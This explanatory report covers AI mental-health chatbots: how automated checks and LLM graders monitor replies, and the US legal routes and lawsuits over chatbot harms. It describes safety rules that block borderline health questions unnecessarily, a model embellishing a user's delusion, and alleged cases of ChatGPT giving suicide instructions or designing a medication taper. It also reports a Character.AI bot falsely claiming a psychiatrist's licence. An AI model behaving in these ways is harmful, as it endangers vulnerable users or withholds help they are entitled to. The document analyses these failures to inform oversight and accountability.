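The cautious rules showed a major drawback when Lyu and colleagues tried them on replies to 500 borderline health questions, chosen because safety software tends to block such questions unnecessarily. After the trainees revised the rules and the team reworded the LLM's questions to match, the share of blocked replies rose from 6% to 16%. Most of the increase occurred because the LLM more often failed to determine whether a person was in acute distress, and the software then assumed that they were. The new rules themselves caused little of it.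 Only 56 of the 500 replies went through unchanged, and most of the others gained a referral line.

The software could instead ask a human whenever it is unsure. For these 500 questions, that would have sent 431 conversations to a person, which is close to prior approval. Ordinary conversations would presumably produce fewer doubtful cases. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the system isn't ready for use with patients.

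The rules would be quite useful for the 2 a.m. message. The referral rule should at least add a line telling the user to contact a professional, and the medication rule would stop a reply that named the drug and suggested half the dose. As worded, though, the medication rule might let through "go back to half your usual tablet", which names no drug. No rule requires the reply to ask about the tablets. The trainees could add one, and software would check within seconds whether it conflicted with the others, but someone has to anticipate each omission.

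### AI graders and psychosis

Companies also use LLMs to grade replies after patients have received them, because LLMs can grade far more conversations than clinicians could read. According to Innolitics, Limbic used an LLM to score the therapy skills in its 19,674 real conversations, and clinicians independently scored 128 of the transcripts. The FDA's proposed monitoring of AI devices might well depend on such graders.

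*Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury* (Reese, Haimes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether LLMs can grade replies to users with psychosis. The researchers rewrote 16 published case descriptions as messages from a user with delusions or hallucinations, and four LLMs replied to each. Two people and three other LLMs answered seven yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether it validated the delusion. Psychologists and psychiatrists helped develop the questions, but the two human raters had no clinical training. The test therefore shows whether an LLM agrees with careful laypeople using clinicians' criteria, not whether it agrees with clinicians.

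The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The two human graders scored 0.80 with each other before they resolved their disagreements. Against their agreed answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.75, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. A majority vote of the three models scored 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

The scores behind this average varied widely by question. The majority vote was almost perfect (0.97) on whether a reply had failed to suggest professional help, but did worst (0.34) on whether a reply had encouraged or embellished the delusion, which may be the most dangerous of the seven faults. One user in the test believed that hostile forces were coming to take their powers, and Meta's Llama advised them to consider "a physical or metaphysical barrier". A company that relied on such graders could count missing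 referrals accurately but undercount replies that encouraged a delusion.

Graders can also agree with each other while using the wrong standard. Reese and colleagues count any challenge to a delusion as a fault. Moore and colleagues marked models down for failing to contradict a delusion, and OpenAI's published example of a good reply contradicts one. A grader could apply either standard consistently, but the same reply could then pass one company's audit and fail another's. Clinicians will have to settle which standard is right by finding out which replies help patients.

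### Which failures each method catches

The studies support a rough comparison, although few of them tested these failures directly.

| Failure | Clinician who reads every draft | Automated check |
|---|---|---|
| Patient states a suicidal plan | Should notice, but perhaps hours later | Catches most cases within seconds |
| Draft recommends a dose | Should notice, unless they have come to trust the drafts | Catches it reliably if a rule covers the wording |
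| Draft ignores the stopped medication | Often misses it, unless they know the patient | Misses it unless a rule requires the question |
| Draft embellishes a delusion | Probably notices if the belief is plainly false | Often misses it |
| Draft is kind but encourages avoidance | May notice, yet still rate the draft highly | Probably misses it |
| Harm builds up over many messages | Misses it if they see only the latest draft | Misses it if it checks one message at a time |

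Automated checks work best on things a rule can specify, such as an explicit threat, a dose or a missing phone number that should have been included. Clinicians can better judge what a message means, particularly when they know the patient, but the review queue leaves them little time. Neither is good at noticing that an important question was never asked. Both can also miss a false belief that grows across sixty messages. A clinician who read the whole conversation once a week might notice that belief sooner than one who approved each reply separately.

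Using both methods should catch more dangerous drafts than either alone. If software missed 10% of them and a clinician missed 30%, only 3% would get past both if their mistakes were unrelated. The real figure would probably be higher, because indirect messages are hard for both. A clinician may also check less carefully after seeing that the software has passed a draft, which would be automation bias again. To measure this influence, a service could hide the software's verdict until the clinician had decided, for at least a sample of drafts.

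Services could also measure what their reviewers miss. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray queue, and a clinic could similarly insert drafts with known faults and block them from reaching patients. Some drafts should contain an obviously wrong dose, and others should answer the 2 a.m. message warmly and fluently but never mention the tablets. If reviewers stop nearly all the wrong doses but approve half of the warm replies, the clinic will know that its clinicians need more time, the patient's record or a rule about medication.

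## Who answers for harm

Even a service that tests its reviewers will miss some dangerous messages, and patients may come to harm as a result. A therapist owes each patient a duty of care and can lose the licence to practise. A software company usually has no such licence and answers mainly under general laws on defective products, deceptive trading and medical devices. People who want a clinician involved think these laws leave too large a gap in accountability, while those who would allow unsupervised use think the laws may be enough. US courts have only begun to decide how they apply to chatbots.

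### The legal routes

| Route | Who brings it | What they must show | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malpractice | Patient or family | The clinician had taken on the patient, fell below the standard of a competent colleague, and so caused the harm | Damages |
| Licensing complaint | Anyone, to the licensing board | The clinician broke professional standards, usually with no need to prove injury | Conditions on the licence, suspension or loss of it |
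| Negligence | User or family | The company owed the user reasonable care, failed to take it, and so caused the harm | Damages |
| Strict product liability | User or family | The product had a defect that caused the harm, however careful the company was | Damages |
| Consumer protection | Regulators, and in some states users | The company traded unfairly or deceptively, for example by overstating a product's safety | Penalties, refunds, court orders |
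| Device law | The FDA | The company sold a medical device without the authorisation it needed | Warnings, seizure, court orders |

Causation is often the hardest thing to prove. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the link between someone else's negligence and the death. They make an exception when a hospital or therapist had taken responsibility for the patient, so a family suing a therapist starts in a stronger position than one suing a software company.

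OpenAI relies on a similar difference in lawsuits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT. The company argued on 7 December that it lacks a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn" about a serious threat to an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI also denied a duty to warn in a Florida case. If courts agree, nobody will have that duty when a user talks only to a chatbot, which would strengthen the case for requiring a clinician.

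Strict liability would help injured users most, because they wouldn't have to prove carelessness. George Mason University (2026) divides strict liability claims into design defects, manufacturing defects and inadequate warnings. Lawsuits over chatbots mostly concern design and warnings. Adam Raine's family, for example, argues that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). But strict liability applies to products, and courts have typically viewed software as a service.

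Negligence doesn't depend on that distinction. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Claimants may also have to show that a safer design was feasible. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) says this is difficult with an LLM, because nobody can trace a particular reply to a piece of programming. A claimant could avoid some of the difficulty by criticising the software around the model, such as an automated check that flagged a conversation but did not interrupt it.

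Federal device law gives injured patients little direct help because they can't sue under it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the FDA's strictest form of approval can also block many state-law claims against a device's maker.

A tool's design can make it clearer who is responsible for harm. The law firm Steptoe describes a diabetes app that its maker, UpDoc, calls the first FDA-cleared software with a patient-facing LLM. The LLM talks to the patient, while a fixed algorithm calculates insulin doses under a plan from the patient's doctor. An investigator could therefore trace a wrong dose to the algorithm or the plan. An AI therapist's functions can't be separated as clearly, because the conversation is the treatment.

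### The ChatGPT cases

Judge Stephen Murphy grouped twelve suits about ChatGPT on 3 February 2026 in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and Adam Raine's father opposed it. The order settled how the court would manage the cases and did not rule on what ChatGPT had done. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits and was before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

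The plaintiffs who asked for the grouping allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT dangerous by design. They say it stored intimate details, imitated human empathy and agreed with users in ways that made them psychologically dependent, and that OpenAI neither tested it properly nor warned anyone. In one of the suits, the family of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, alleges that ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

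Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents two of the more recent plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, alleges that months of manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, from which it says both are recovering. It also represents Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias, from Lebanon, died in April 2026. Habib told KQED that ChatGPT had made his son believe that a person of his character was going to suffer (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). The suit alleges that when Mathias expressed suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted the emergency services.

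In the Raine case, the family alleges that ChatGPT gave Adam Raine instructions for suicide and offered to help write a note. It also alleges that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become but did not end them (Fortune, 2025).

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Claims Journal (2025), the company argued in its answer to the court that Adam had told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources or trusted people more than 100 times. Kang (2025) reports in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* that OpenAI also blames his misuse of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act." In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objects that the complaint quoted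 his chats selectively.

Neither side's strongest fact settles the case. A chatbot could recommend a helpline 100 times and still give dangerous help. GPT-4o, for example, urged a test user to contact a professional and then named a bridge. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts don't rule out OpenAI's liability either, because under California law a defect or careless act need only be a substantial factor in the harm, not the only cause.

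In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy brought the claim that most resembles the 2 a.m. conversation. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. They argue that it was effectively practising medicine without a licence, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

In a separate federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg alleges that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg refused to pause the suit while related state proceedings continued (Daily Journal, 2026). Like the San Francisco order, that ruling was procedural.

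### Character.AI and the Pennsylvania suit

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose users create characters and talk to them, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let much of the case proceed. Character.AI argued that its chatbot was a service, but the judge treated it as a product for claims about specific design features.

Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protects users' right to receive the chatbot's words. The judge let the company raise users' rights but was not prepared to hold that the output was protected speech. Google and Character.AI's two founders had to stay in the case, according to Tech Justice Law.

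A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The ruling also does not bind the judge in San Francisco. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's suit and several others brought by families, so no jury would decide the question in those cases.

AI companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from claims over content that other people supply. National Law Review expects plaintiffs to respond by focusing on features the companies designed. The defence looks weaker for an LLM than for a social network, because the company's own model generates the replies.

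Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI avoids the problem of proving that the chatbot caused harm. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May, asks a court to stop what the state calls the unlawful practice of medicine. It relies on a general medical licensing law, separate from the AI-therapy laws and their penalties.

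According to the petition, a state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment, then told him that assessing whether medication might help was within its remit as a doctor. It claimed to hold a Pennsylvania licence and gave a licence number, which the state says is invalid. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

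These are the state's allegations. The licensing law lets a court forbid unlicensed practice without proof that Emilie injured anyone, but Pennsylvania does have to persuade the court that a company practises medicine when its software claims to be a doctor. Users have created more than 18 million characters on the site, so Character.AI could argue that whoever wrote Emilie's description is responsible for it. That argument would be much weaker for the licence number if the LLM invented it.

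The problem extends beyond one company. In June 2026, Spotlight PA reporters got chatbots on five websites to claim Pennsylvania medical licences (White, 2026, *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors*). A court order could stop such claims, but it wouldn't compensate a patient who had already followed such a chatbot's advice.

### Federal and state consumer regulators

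The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, can compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it sent such orders to seven companies whose chatbots act as companions, including Character.AI, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and OpenAI, asking how they test for and limit harm to children. Steptoe described the orders as still outstanding in the summer of 2026. The FTC may publish what it learns or bring cases.

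On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona and West Virginia, announced separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that many of the accusations resemble claims that Meta had recently settled. An attorney general can act for many users at once, including those whose losses are too small to justify hiring a lawyer.

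### The supervising clinician

Under professional ethics codes, clinicians remain responsible for their own decisions when they use software. The American Psychological Association's code holds psychologists responsible for how they interpret and use a test, even if an automated service scored it. It also limits them to work they are competent to do. When they delegate a task, they must choose someone competent and check that they do it properly.

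The delegation rule concerns people, but it is a sensible guide to supervising an AI therapist. A psychologist would need to know which patients the tool suits, what it does in a crisis and how often its risk detector misses someone at risk. If the company won't disclose the detector's recall, a psychologist probably could not supervise the tool competently.

Fulmer and colleagues offer related advice for counsellors whose clients use LLMs on their own initiative. The developer or the organisation that deploys the tool may be partly responsible for a problem, but counsellors remain responsible for their own professional decisions. Where appropriate, they should discuss LLM use and its privacy limits as part of informed consent. After a serious incident, they should record the timeline and the messages that led up to it.

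A clinician who chooses the tool for the patient should do at least as much. Consent to a supervised service means little unless patients know who reads their conversations and how soon.

Critics of supervised services worry that clinicians will be blamed for systems they can't control. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose a company gives one psychologist 1,000 patients and raises the alert threshold to keep the number of alerts manageable. The psychologist can't lower the threshold or hire a colleague, but their name is on the patient's record when an alert fails to arrive.

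Existing law could make this worse. In most US states, the maker of a prescription drug or device can meet its duty to warn patients by warning the doctor who prescribes it. If courts extended that rule to AI therapy, a company could send clinicians a long document about the tool's limitations and then argue that they were responsible for any failure to act on it.

Supporters answer that a named person can correct problems. A lawsuit may take years and, at best, ends in money or a court order. A responsible clinician can call the patient the next morning, change the treatment and report the fault before it affects someone else. If they don't, a licensing board can demand an explanation.

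This is a good reason to have a named clinician, but not a reason to make the clinician bear all the liability. Rhode Island's law sensibly exempts the provider from responsibility for the vendor's part. The clinician also needs enough control to justify the responsibility, including the power to refuse new patients, lower the alert threshold and suspend the tool.

### One missed warning in two settings

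Suppose the message about medication and feeling like a burden scores just below the alert threshold. The tool replies kindly but never asks about the medication. Two days later the user attempts suicide and survives.

| | Supervised service | Consumer app with no clinician |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | The clinician, through a malpractice claim or licensing complaint | Nobody with a professional duty to the user |
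| Organisation | The provider, for too few staff or a poor review schedule | The app company, for negligence or a defective product |
| Software suppliers | The therapy tool's maker, and perhaps the maker of the base model | Perhaps the maker of the base model, if another company supplied it |
| Records of the user's care | Assessment, medication list, consent form, transcript, and a log of alerts and reviews | Transcript, and whatever the user entered when signing up |
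| Technical records | Risk score, threshold, model version and test results, mostly held by the maker | The same kinds of record, if the company kept them |

In the supervised service, the log would help separate the clinician's mistakes from the organisation's. If the clinician read the transcript the next morning and overlooked the medication, a malpractice claim would be fairly strong. If the provider had scheduled the first review for Friday and the attempt came on Wednesday, the clinician may have done everything the job allowed, and the schedule would more likely be at fault. If the maker knew that its detector often missed indirect messages and told nobody, the maker's conduct would come into question. In each case, the patient would still have to show that a better response would probably have prevented the attempt.

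The app's user would have fewer people to pursue and less evidence. The company could argue that it provides a service, that it owed no duty to intervene, or that it told users in its terms not to rely on the app. A claim under California's companion-chatbot law might fail because the message did not mention suicide. Utah's legal defence for companies that file a safety policy would not apply to a negligence suit.

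Some apps may offer a partial substitute for a clinician. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced a feature that would let adults choose a trusted contact to be notified when they might need support. The contact could call immediately but would have no professional duty to do so, and would never be notified if the feature depended on the same risk score that missed the risk.

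The user could probably save a copy of the conversation, but the risk score and the company's test results would be harder to obtain. Those records matter because they would show whether the software missed the danger or, as the Raine family alleges, detected it and did nothing. A patient of the supervised service could at least request their medical record without suing. Legislators could narrow this difference in access by requiring every mental-health tool to keep its risk scores, alert thresholds and model versions for several years, and to release them to a user who has been seriously harmed.
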